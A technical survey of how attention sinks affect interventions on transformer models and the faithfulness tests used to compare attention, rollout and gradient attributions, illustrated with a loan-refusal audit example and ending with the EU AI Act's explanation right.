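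Replacing the content tests whether the model depends on that particular content. The auditor can put another word in the same place or insert another value vector inside the model. If D had a value of 1, like an ordinary word, the output would rise to 1.15. Fesser and colleagues similarly found that, for no-op sinks in image models, inserting an ordinary token's value vector was much more disruptive than zeroing the sink's own. The model can therefore depend on a value being near zero even though zeroing it does nothing.

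The fifth intervention, activation patching, copies an internal vector from a run on a different input to test whether that vector carries the difference between the two inputs. Suppose a second application says "repaid" instead of "defaulted". The value of "repaid" is −1 and the attention weights are the same, so the output is 0.10. Copying the value of "defaulted" into this run restores the output to 0.35. Copying the value of D or "renting" changes nothing, because those values are the same in both applications. "Renting" therefore scores zero, although it adds 0.15 to both outputs.

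### Removing the first tokens from the cache

Text generators keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory but can make predictions much worse, even if the first tokens contain nothing useful. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports a test of this on a 65,000-token book. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. It was 5.60 when line breaks replaced the first four tokens, so the model needed tokens in those positions but hardly depended on what they were.

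The size of the damage varied greatly between models. The researchers repeated the test on a longer collection of books, with caches of 2,048 tokens, or 4,096 for Llama 2.

| Perplexity | Latest tokens only | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,360 | 9.6 |
| MPT 7B | 460 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.6 | 12.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.9 | 12.1 |

Keeping only the first token in Llama 2 7B left perplexity at 11.9, so several tokens share the sink's role in this model. The researchers suggested that this happens because the model's training texts did not all begin with the same token. To test this, they trained models with 160 million parameters. An ordinary model had a perplexity of 27.9 without the first tokens and 18.1 with four of them. A model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text reached 18.0 with only that token, but its perplexity rose to 1,235 without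 it.

Removing a token from the cache removes both its score and its value vector, so these experiments cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers attributed the collapse to the loss of the score, because removing a large part of the softmax denominator changes every other weight.

### Replacing the sink's update with a fixed vector

If a sink's content doesn't matter, a constant might be able to replace it. Su and colleagues describe earlier findings that sinks add nearly the same vector at every position and for every input. They also cite a GPT-2 model that developed no sink when trained with an explicit learned key and value in each head.

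In *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, a Japanese paper on sinks as bias terms, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tried the substitution in already-trained models. For each layer, they averaged the vector that the first token adds to each position over 100 texts, then used this fixed vector in place of the actual one on 100 other texts. For comparison, they also removed the first token's contribution without replacing it. Neither intervention directly changes the attention weights in the layer where it is applied.

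| Model | Original perplexity | Increase with fixed vector | Increase with contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.94 | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.00 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.44 | 7.31 | 4.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.25 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.81 | 6.81 | 58.19 |

In Mistral and Llama 2, the fixed vector preserved almost all of the model's quality. These two models depend on what the sink adds, but not on how it varies between texts and positions. This was not true of the other three models, and in both Qwen models the fixed vector did more damage than removing the contribution altogether. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that in Pythia, learned constants in the attention layers may supply the constant part, while the sink supplies something that varies. Qwen2.5 also has such constants, but Qwen3 doesn't, and they do not explain its result.

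Most of the damage came from the early layers. In the middle 40% of layers, the fixed vector raised perplexity by at most 0.19 in every model except Pythia, where the increase was 1.38. One possible reason is that the published formula applies the replacement at every position, including the first, which could disturb the sink in later layers.

The experiment also provides little information about how the sink affects other tokens' weights. In the loan example, a fixed zero vector would replace D's contribution exactly, but the replacement wouldn't reveal that effect.

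### Choosing which output to measure

Whether a sink matters also depends on what the auditor measures. Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise over many steps, and their attention has no causal mask. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the most-attended token in each head at each step of Stable Diffusion 3. In the middle layer they focused on, this token received about 9.5% of the attention on average, far less than a typical first-token sink receives in a text generator.

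Over 553 prompts, blocking these tokens changed a standard score of image-prompt match by −0.0005. The confidence interval included zero, and Wu and Summa had set 0.002 as the smallest change that would matter in practice. But the images looked different. In a stronger test on 64 prompts, which blocked the same token in all heads, blocking the most-attended token changed the image about six times as much as blocking a random token (0.347 compared with 0.053 in perceptual distance). When they blocked ten or more tokens, a score trained to predict human preferences also fell more for sinks than for random tokens.

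The model therefore did not need the sinks to match the prompt, but they strongly influenced which matching image it produced. Similarly, a token in a loan application might change the wording of a refusal letter without changing the decision. An auditor who wants to explain the decision should measure the difference between the refusal and approval scores, because a change in the letter could reflect a change in either the wording or the decision.

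A larger change isn't always harmful either. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction into a sequence of movements. Its beginning-of-sequence token receives much of the attention and has a short value vector. They compared three interventions on this token in 15 starting situations by how far each shifted the planned movements. They also ran each intervention on 250 attempts at household tasks.

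| Intervention on the beginning-of-sequence token | Median change in movements | Tasks completed out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Set the value to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Block attention to it | 0.036 | 116 |
| Use its value from another situation | 0.003 | 107 |

Here, zeroing the token's value vector had a larger effect than blocking attention to it, the reverse of the loan example. The vector was short but not zero, and nearly the same in every situation, so it acted as a constant that influenced the movements. Blocking also removes this constant, but it gives the freed attention to other tokens, which may have offset part of the loss.

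Zeroing the token's value improved the robot's success rate. A second run gave a smaller improvement, of 6 percentage points, and Zheng and colleagues report the gain for only one trained model. The intervention shows that the model used the token, but not that using it helped.

### Interventions as attributions

An auditor can use an intervention for attribution by applying it to one token at a time. The methods differ in what they keep fixed and how many model runs they require.

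Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, sets token *j*'s value vector to zero in all heads of a layer and compares the layer's output at position *i* before and after:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the original output and $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without *j*'s value. Both include the effects of the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward network. The researchers chose not to delete the token's whole vector because this would change its query and key, and so shift attention throughout the layer.

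Combining the layers with attention rollout gives scores for the input words. In a BERT model trained on grammatical agreement, the rank correlation between these scores and the effect of blanking out each word was 0.31, compared with −0.07 for raw attention, which is a clear improvement but still a weak match. In a causal model, the combined scores could also favour early tokens, as rollout does. The cosine distance has no sign, so it can't show whether a word helped or hurt the applicant. An auditor who needs to know this should zero the word's value and measure the refusal score directly.

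For a text of *n* tokens, value zeroing recomputes each layer about *n* times, which takes roughly as much compute as *n* full runs of the model. A 1,000-token application would need about 1,000 runs, while a gradient needs one forward and one backward pass.

Attention knockout blocks chosen attention connections in several neighbouring layers at once. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to trace how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last position's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered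 it by 35% to 45%.

Part of this effect came from the first position. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking attention to it usually hurt the prediction, regardless of which token was there. When they repeated the experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks remained, so the results still supported their account of when information reaches the last position, but blocking the sink had inflated the size of the drops.

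Knockout needs one run for each combination of token group and layer window. Testing two groups at all 48 layers of GPT-2 takes 96 runs per sentence, and testing 1,000 tokens separately would take 48,000.

Activation patching can locate more than attention connections, because the auditor can copy any internal vector. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its internal vectors. A second run uses a corrupted prompt with "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower", and a third repeats this prompt with one stored vector copied in. If *y* is the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome", the effect is

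$$\text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the original answer, and 0 means it did nothing. With the loan output as *y*, the effect is 1 for the value of "defaulted" and 0 for the other two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends score differences over probabilities, which exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

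Copying a vector from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the original vector was necessary. If the application mentions the default twice, either mention may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

Patching every position in every layer of a 32-layer model would take 32,000 runs for a 1,000-token application. Attribution patching, which is based on input times gradient, approximates all these effects with a few runs but is unreliable where a softmax is saturated. An auditor could use it to find candidate positions and layers, then run the actual patches on those.

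### Objections to interventions

A common objection is that an altered model may behave differently from the model in normal use. Text generators almost never run without their sink, so a perplexity of 5,158 after removing it shows that the model breaks, but not what the sink contributes to an ordinary prediction. Corrupting the input can cause a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a word for a related one with adding random noise to its vector. In one test on factual recall, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as word swaps did. In another test, noise made a head that earlier work had found helpful appear to harm the prediction, and the head's normal attention pattern largely disappeared.

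An auditor can reduce this problem by using realistic replacements and leaving the sink unchanged when testing other tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) disables heads by restricting their attention to the first token and the current one. Many heads already behave similarly when there is nothing to gather, so this should disturb the model less than blocking all of their attention. Gradual interventions are also informative. For example, Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank a sink's value vector step by step.

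Another objection is that a small effect doesn't prove that a token was unimportant, because the model can compensate. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that when sinks in vision transformers were masked one after another, substitute tokens developed the same very large vectors. In some vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues' edit to the keys of image sinks moved attention from those sinks back to the text sink. An auditor can measure attention again after the intervention and, if a substitute has appeared, block both tokens together.

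The model can also compensate by using copies of the content stored at other tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blocks attention from a later token to an earlier reasoning step, but does not account for how removing that step would change the keys and values of the steps in between. Similarly, blocking attention from the last position of a long application to "defaulted" would not remove the information about that word already stored at the next full stop. Deleting or replacing the word in the text would also remove that stored information. The same problem arises across layers. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the non-subject words in only one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the prediction hardly changed, but it did change when they blocked wider windows of layers.

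The effect of blocking one token also depends on which others are present, and sinks make this especially serious. With D in place, blocking "renting" lowers the output from 0.35 to 0.235, which makes the word look like a reason for refusal. Once D is blocked, also blocking "renting" raises the output from 1.75 to 4, which makes the word look like evidence in the applicant's favour. The effect changes sign because the value of "renting" is 1, which is above the head's original output but below its output without D.

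Testing every combination would account for all such interactions, but 20 tokens have more than a million combinations. It is more practical to keep the sink in place throughout and test the pairs or groups likely to interact, such as two mentions of the same debt. Zeroing values avoids these interactions within a single head, where the effects of "renting" and "defaulted" add up to 0.35, but later layers can still make them interact.

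Finally, the result depends on the replacement. Replacing the value of "defaulted" with zero lowers the loan output by 0.20. Replacing it with the −1 of "repaid" lowers the output by 0.25, and replacing it with the 5 of a worse word would raise the output by 0.05. All three results are valid, since each compares the application with a different alternative. The auditor should choose the alternative that fits the applicant's question, such as "repaid" if the applicant asks what would have happened without the default.

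For an open question, it is better to use several replacements and report the range. Zheng and colleagues did this for the first and last tokens in the robot's sequence of movements, replacing the directions of their value vectors with those from three other situations. The success rate fell by 3.6, 7.2 and 3.2 percentage points. Even this range is hard to interpret, because two runs of the unaltered model disagreed on the outcome of 7% to 11% of attempts. An auditor should therefore repeat the unaltered run and treat differences as small as those between the repeats as noise.

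It also helps to compare an intervention with a similar one that should have no effect. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention between a cultural item and the identity associated with it, then between the same item and an unrelated identity. If both had the same effect, the cause could be attention moving elsewhere.

### Swapping the content of a high-attention token

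When a token receives a large share of attention, an auditor can test whether it carries content by changing its content, keeping its position fixed, and comparing the outputs. The position has to stay fixed because a sink may depend on it, as Ran-Milo and colleagues showed for GPT-2.

The auditor can make the swap in the text, if the new word has the same number of tokens, or inside the model, using a value vector from another input. If several different swaps barely change the output but blocking the token or zeroing its value changes it a lot, the output probably depends on the token's presence but not on its particular content. The first four tokens in Llama 2 13B fit this pattern, and so does the robot model's beginning-of-sequence token.

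A swap on an ordinary token shows whether the test can detect content at all. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the value-vector directions of two tokens near the start of the robot's movements, the success rate fell by 28.4 percentage points.

An auditor learns nothing new by swapping the value vectors of a causal text generator's beginning-of-sequence token between applications, because those vectors are always the same. The robot model's token, however, can attend to the images and the instruction, so its value vector could have carried information about the situation.

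The test is most useful for full stops and other sinks that come after part of the text. Changing a full stop to a semicolon only tests the punctuation mark. To test what the model has stored there, the auditor can run a second application in which "repaid" replaces "defaulted", and copy the full stop's value vectors from that run into the original one. The auditor should copy the vectors in all layers, since a single layer might hold only part of the information. If the refusal score falls, the full stop was carrying information about the default. The second application has to differ in the relevant fact. If its applicant had also defaulted, the score could stay the same even if the model had read the default from the full stop.

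## Head-to-head tests of faithfulness

An auditor who cannot intervene on every token can use a faster attribution method and check its result with a few interventions. If the tokens it ranks highest drove the decision, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. Researchers have compared attention, rollout and gradient methods this way, but the results depend heavily on whether the sink can be among the tokens removed.

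### What each test measures

Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads the text *x*, and let $R_k$ be the set of tokens that make up the top *k* percent of an attribution. Write $x^{\setminus R_k}$ for the text without those tokens and $x^{R_k}$ for the text with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, average over a set *B* of percentages:

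$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R_k})\bigr], \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{R_k})\bigr]$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency measures how much probability the model loses when given only the top tokens, so lower is better.

Jantsch and colleagues use versions called disruption and recovery, which track the probability of the correct next token directly. Disruption is the area under the curve of $s(x^{\setminus R_k})$ as *k* grows, and recovery is the corresponding area for $s(x^{R_k})$. Their total score is recovery minus disruption. If all four quantities use the same percentages and scale, this total equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, since $s(x)$ cancels.

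Rank correlation tests the whole ordering of the tokens. The tester removes each token in turn, records how much the output changes, and computes the rank correlation between these changes and the sizes of the attribution scores. Abnar and Zuidema's original test of rollout was of this kind.

None of these tests checks the sign of a score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed one that does. It takes the token with the largest score in absolute value, $e_*$, and removes it. The attribution violates faithfulness if

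$$e_*\cdot\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus *})\bigr] < 0$$

A violation occurs when a token with a positive score was suppressing the answer, or a token with a negative score was supporting it. In the loan example, raw attention gives its largest score to the beginning-of-sequence token D. Blocking attention to D raises the refusal output from 0.35 to 1.75, which is a violation. Setting D's value to zero doesn't change the output, so the same attribution passes with that form of removal.

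Infidelity is stricter still, because it asks the scores to predict the size of each change. For a random perturbation *I* of the input and a vector of scores $\phi$, it is the average of

$$\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2$$

and lower is better. An attribution can put every token in the right order and still do badly here if its scores are on the wrong scale.

### An early comparison

In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on nine datasets. Most of their models were recurrent or convolutional networks with an attention layer. The only Transformers were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answered questions about images. For each test, the researchers averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, setting the attention on it to zero, and replacing it with a mask token (or a zero vector for image regions).

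| Average for the two Transformers | Violations (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) | Rank correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.000 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 | 0.190 | 0.105 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.150 | 0.360 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 0.423 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Input × gradient | 0.501 | 0.090 | 0.159 | 0.321 |
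| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 | 0.139 | 0.318 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.212 | 0.318 | 0.093 | 0.434 |

Rollout came close to random on three of the four tests and was only slightly better than random on rank correlation. Raw attention from the last layer did clearly better on everything except violations. Chefer and colleagues' method, which multiplies attention by its gradient through all the layers, scored best on every test. Neither model has a causal mask, so the absorbing first token cannot explain rollout's poor result.

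Raw attention's violation rate of 0.454 means that removing the top-ranked token made the model *more* confident in its answer almost half the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention having no sign, but their follow-up experiment suggests that multiplying attention by the gradient's size helps at least as much as multiplying it by the gradient's sign. On one set of questions about images, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.40. Multiplying the weights by only the sign of the gradient lowered the rate to 0.27, multiplying by only its absolute value lowered it to 0.25, and multiplying by the full gradient lowered it to 0.06. The absolute value adds no sign, so it evidently helps by moving a different token to the top.

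The best-scoring method in the table also sets negative products to zero, so its output never includes evidence against an answer. It can still pass the violation test because the test checks only one token. From a low violation rate, a refused applicant can infer that the highlighted word probably did count against them, but not whether the map omits words that counted in their favour.

Still, the test detects tokens with the wrong sign, which the other tests miss. When Liu and colleagues grouped examples by violation rate, the scores for sufficiency and the other established tests barely differed between groups. Those tests remove many tokens at once, so one token with the wrong sign has little effect on their scores.

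### Plain attention against rollout in text generators

In a newer comparison, Jantsch and colleagues tested attributions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Known 1000, where the model completes short factual statements; SQuAD, where it answers a question from a passage; and IMDb, where it judges whether a film review is positive. They removed tokens by setting their input vectors to zero. The "mean attention" method averages the attention from the last token.

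| Total score (recovery minus disruption) | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The last row is the method Jantsch and colleagues propose. Of the other methods in the table, the simplest attention score ranks first on all three datasets, which seems surprising given so much evidence that attention weights are misleading.

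The design of the test partly explains this result. On Known 1000, the researchers left special tokens out of the ablation. On SQuAD and IMDb, they removed tokens only from the passage or the review and kept the rest of the prompt. The beginning-of-sequence token was therefore never removed, and mean attention could not lose points for ranking it first. The test measured how well attention orders the remaining tokens, and attention is a much better guide to those, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone found for Llama 3.1 8B.

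Protecting the sink helps rollout less, because rollout still favours the earliest remaining tokens. Averaging attention across layers does not have this bias. If the last token attends strongly to the answer in a few layers, that link keeps its full share of the average, whereas rollout mixes it with indirect paths through 32 layers. The tasks probably also favour direct links, since a SQuAD answer is usually a short span of the passage that the last token can attend to directly.

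On IMDb, where the evidence is spread over the review, the scores are much lower, and mean attention scores almost the same as integrated gradients. The test also can't distinguish methods well there. Random scores give a recovery of 85.93 and a disruption of 84.44, so removing a few words from a review seldom changes the answer much.

Rollout's score of 2.46 on Known 1000 is below the random score. Jantsch and colleagues also report below-random rollout scores on this dataset for Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral 7B. The reason is unclear. A bias towards early tokens does not obviously explain it, because the statements in Known 1000 often begin with their subject.

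Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, give further evidence that the problem is how rollout combines the weights. They also used Llama 3.1 8B and SQuAD, with 350 questions, and left special tokens and instructions out of the scoring. They blocked attention to up to 20% of the passage's tokens, starting once with those a method ranked most influential and once with those it ranked least influential. The method's score is the difference between the two orders in how much the new answers' text overlapped with the original answers. Rollout scored 0.082, the relevance-propagation method AttnLRP scored 0.323, and random rankings scored about zero.

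Their own method, which uses only attention weights, got 0.315. With $m_{li}$ for the largest attention weight that any head in layer *l* gives from the last position to token *i* (plus a small correction for attention to words the model has already generated), the score is

$$C_i = \prod_{l}\bigl(0.8\,m_{li} + 0.2\bigr)$$

Like rollout, Lan and colleagues' formula multiplies across layers, but it never follows a path through another token. The 0.2 prevents a single layer with no attention on a token from reducing that token's score to zero. This model's attention weights evidently contain most of the information the test rewards, and rollout loses it. The formula would still rank a strong attention sink near the top, so its good result depends on excluding special tokens.

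### How special tokens decide the ranking

The loan example shows how much this exclusion matters. Raw attention ranks D first and "renting" second, while attention multiplied by the values ranks "defaulted" first. The table shows how much the refusal output changes when a tester removes each method's top token.

| How the test removes tokens | Top token by attention | Top token by attention × value |
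|---|---|---|
| Blocks attention; D can go | +1.40 (D) | −0.192 ("defaulted") |
| Sets the value to zero; D can go | 0 (D) | −0.20 ("defaulted") |
| Blocks attention; D stays | −0.115 ("renting") | −0.192 ("defaulted") |
| Sets the value to zero; D stays | −0.15 ("renting") | −0.20 ("defaulted") |

If the test measures the size of the change, raw attention does better by a factor of seven in the first row and worse in the other three. The model and the attributions are the same throughout.

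In this small example, removing D makes refusal stronger, so a test that counts only falls in the output would penalize raw attention. Tests on large text generators tend to err in the other direction. Barbero and colleagues found that these models predict text far worse without their sink, and a model that has stopped working usually gives less probability to any particular answer. A test that removes the sink therefore rewards any method that ranked it high, because the model cannot work without that token.

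Recovery tests further reward a method for ranking the sink first, because the sink is then present from the first step of the curve and the model works throughout. If a method correctly reports that the sink holds no content, the sink is left out until near the end, and the model has to answer without it for most of the test. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected the sinks in their main removal tests for a similar reason.

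Other researchers protect different tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* holds Llama's beginning-of-text token and chat markers fixed during perturbation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attributions for vision-language models, exempts the chat template but lets the test remove any image token. This protects a sink at the start of the prompt, but not the image sinks that many of these models have. If an image sink affects the output, as in Gemma-4, a method could still raise its score by ranking a patch of background first.

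Protecting only the first token can also unfairly penalize methods that attribute importance to punctuation. A full stop may hold content gathered from earlier words. If the test zeroes the full stop's input vector, the position can still gather that content in later layers, so the output hardly changes and the attribution scores poorly. Blocking attention to the full stop would change the output more, and the attribution would score well. The removal method also matters for the sink, because erasing the first token's embedding barely weakens a position-based sink like the one Ran-Milo and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

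A tester can check whether sinks affect the ranking by scoring each method twice, once with the sinks protected and once without. If the order of the methods changes, the published ranking partly reflects how they treat sinks. The comparisons above report only one version of the test.

### Controlling how much the test keeps

Removing tokens outright produces texts unlike anything the model saw in training. A softer test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so that weakly ranked tokens sometimes survive. If $a_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 and $x_i$ the token's input vector, the model receives

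$$x_i' = e_i\,x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(a_i)$$

where $e_i$ is 1 with probability $a_i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\Delta(x')$ be the distance between the model's output probabilities on the original and the altered text, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every input vector is zero. The soft versions of the two standard tests are then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta(x')\bigr)}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta(\bar x')}{\Delta_0}$$

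where $\bar x'$ keeps each token with probability $1-a_i$ instead. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that this favours methods with large scores. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, plain gradients kept 21 and got 0.087, and value zeroing kept only 8 and got 0.032. Random scores beat every established method in that comparison because they kept more words in the model's input.

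Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\gamma$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^{\gamma} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.64 and 0.04, for instance, average 0.34. With $\gamma = 0.5$ they become 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and keep the same order. Every method now keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

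In the corrected test, random scores ranked last for sufficiency on both models in the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but no method was clearly best. On Llama 3.1 8B, six methods, including raw attention, had average sufficiency scores between 0.49 and 0.51. Raw attention ranked first in another run on Llama 3.1 70B.

For comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own gradient method, Grad-ELLM, has the highest average in all three models. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.919, while raw attention scored 0.768, slightly below the 0.779 for random scores. One of the five datasets, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, dominates these averages because its scores were between about 1.6 and 2.4, while no score on the others reached 0.82. Without BoolQ, value zeroing and raw attention would lead with 0.57, followed by Grad-ELLM with 0.55 and random scores with 0.50. Huang and Chan also used these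 same test scores to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, an advantage the other methods did not have.

A second protocol is more informative about attention itself. Huang and Chan stored the attention weights from the original text and reused them for the altered text, so removing a token could not redirect attention. This resembles setting values to zero in the loan example. Several methods then consistently did better than raw attention, which Huang and Chan take as a sign that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output. The gaps are small. On Llama, average sufficiency was 0.569 for raw attention and 0.582 for input times gradient.

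When a test reuses the stored attention weights, a sink can affect the output only through the content it passes on. Dropping the sink's input vector can change every other weight if the model recomputes its attention. The test with stored weights is therefore better for finding which words supplied the content of a decision, but auditors need the model to recompute if they want to know what would happen to a different application.

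### Ablation as method and judge

All these comparisons judge attributions by removing parts of the input, and some of the attribution methods also work by removal. Huang and Chan point out that value zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in a probability-based deletion test, because it measures much the same effect as the test. Winning such a test shows that a method agrees with ablation, which is good evidence of faithfulness only if ablation is the right standard.

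Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, evaluate one attribution method with a test that nearly duplicates it. The method replaces a sentence of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Their deletion test does essentially the same thing, except that it replaces sentences cumulatively.

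A second test, which did not rely on ablation, added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured how many of the necessary sentences got a roughly equal share of the attribution. The two tests gave conflicting results for both Qwen 3 models.

| Arithmetic problems | Necessary sentences covered (higher is better) | Deletion test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, integrated gradients | 0.382 | 0.310 |
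| Qwen 3 4B, sentence replacement | 0.191 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.204 |
| Qwen 3 8B, sentence replacement | 0.230 | 0.195 |

The coverage test also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model used every necessary sentence, and used them about equally. This makes it closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. For each Llama 3 model, both tests favored the same method, but that method differed between models. Integrated gradients won both tests on the 3B model and lost both on the 8B model.

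Value zeroing doesn't always reach its theoretical bound either. In Huang and Chan's deletion test, it came first on Llama but behind raw attention on Mistral (0.283 compared with 0.302). This may be partly because they counted changed answers instead of changes in probability. Effects measured one token at a time also don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing many tokens together.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets out two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores should predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training should have covered inputs like the ones those interventions produce. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe small changes, and most ablation tests fail the second. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their zeroed inputs may be unlike the training data. They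 checked their method's ranking of 1,024 attention heads against exact activation patching and found a correlation of 0.80. This supports the head ranking, but they did not run the same check for input tokens.

### When two sound tests disagree

Even with a perfect ablation method, an auditor would still have to choose between tests. Suppose an application mentions a default twice. Either mention alone brings the probability of refusal to 0.6, a second mention adds nothing, and "renting" adds 0.3, so the probability is 0.9 with everything present.

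One attribution highlights the first mention of the default. Keeping only that mention lowers the model's output from 0.9 to 0.6, so its sufficiency score is 0.3 (lower is better). Removing it changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness score is 0 (higher is better). Another attribution highlights "renting" and scores 0.6 on sufficiency and 0.3 on comprehensiveness. Both tests measure the model correctly, but the first attribution does better on sufficiency and the second does better on comprehensiveness.

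Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. In their account, the tests check different claims: that the decision depended on certain words, that those words were enough to produce it, or that the attribution's scores predict how the output would change. A tester also has to choose which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that testers must justify these choices by how the explanation will be used, because better measurement cannot settle them.

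Two methods can score the same on a combined measure, such as Jantsch and colleagues' total, even though one finds words that the decision depended on and the other finds words that were enough to produce it. An auditor should therefore look at disruption and recovery separately.

### What the studies agree on

Rollout does badly in all of these comparisons. Mean attention beats it in all 11 model-dataset pairs with published scores across the five Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of Jantsch and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found the same order in most tests on models without a causal mask, and Lan and colleagues found that a different way of combining attention weights did far better than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model, where rollout clearly beat the last layer's raw attention, now looks like the exception. The comparisons remove tokens in different ways, so the result probably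 doesn't depend on any one method.

They also agree that attention becomes more faithful when a method adds information about what the attended tokens contribute. Attention times gradient scored best on all four tests of Liu and colleagues' Transformers. Layer-wise target propagation, which traces both the content and the attention weights, scored best in 9 of the 11 pairs. Its developers ran that comparison themselves, but the pattern fits the older result, which came from a different group and a different kind of model.

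There is no such agreement about whether gradients are better than plain attention. Mean attention beat integrated gradients in 10 of the 11 pairs, sometimes by a wide margin (79.86 versus 8.60 for Qwen3 4B on SQuAD). The exception was Mistral 7B on Known 1000, where integrated gradients scored 28.42 and mean attention 23.66. On SQuAD, mean attention scored higher for the same Mistral model, 55.21 to 47.31. A published ranking of these two methods on one model and task is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them on another.

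## Using attributions in an audit

No attribution method is best for every model and task, so an auditor has to choose one that suits the question. Attention works best for finding which passage of a long context led to a bad output. It is weaker evidence about which words decided a single case, and weaker still about whether a model ignored a protected attribute.

### What the EU AI Act requires

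A refused loan applicant in the European Union may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The right covers decisions that a lender or other organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's page for the text, the lender must then give the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

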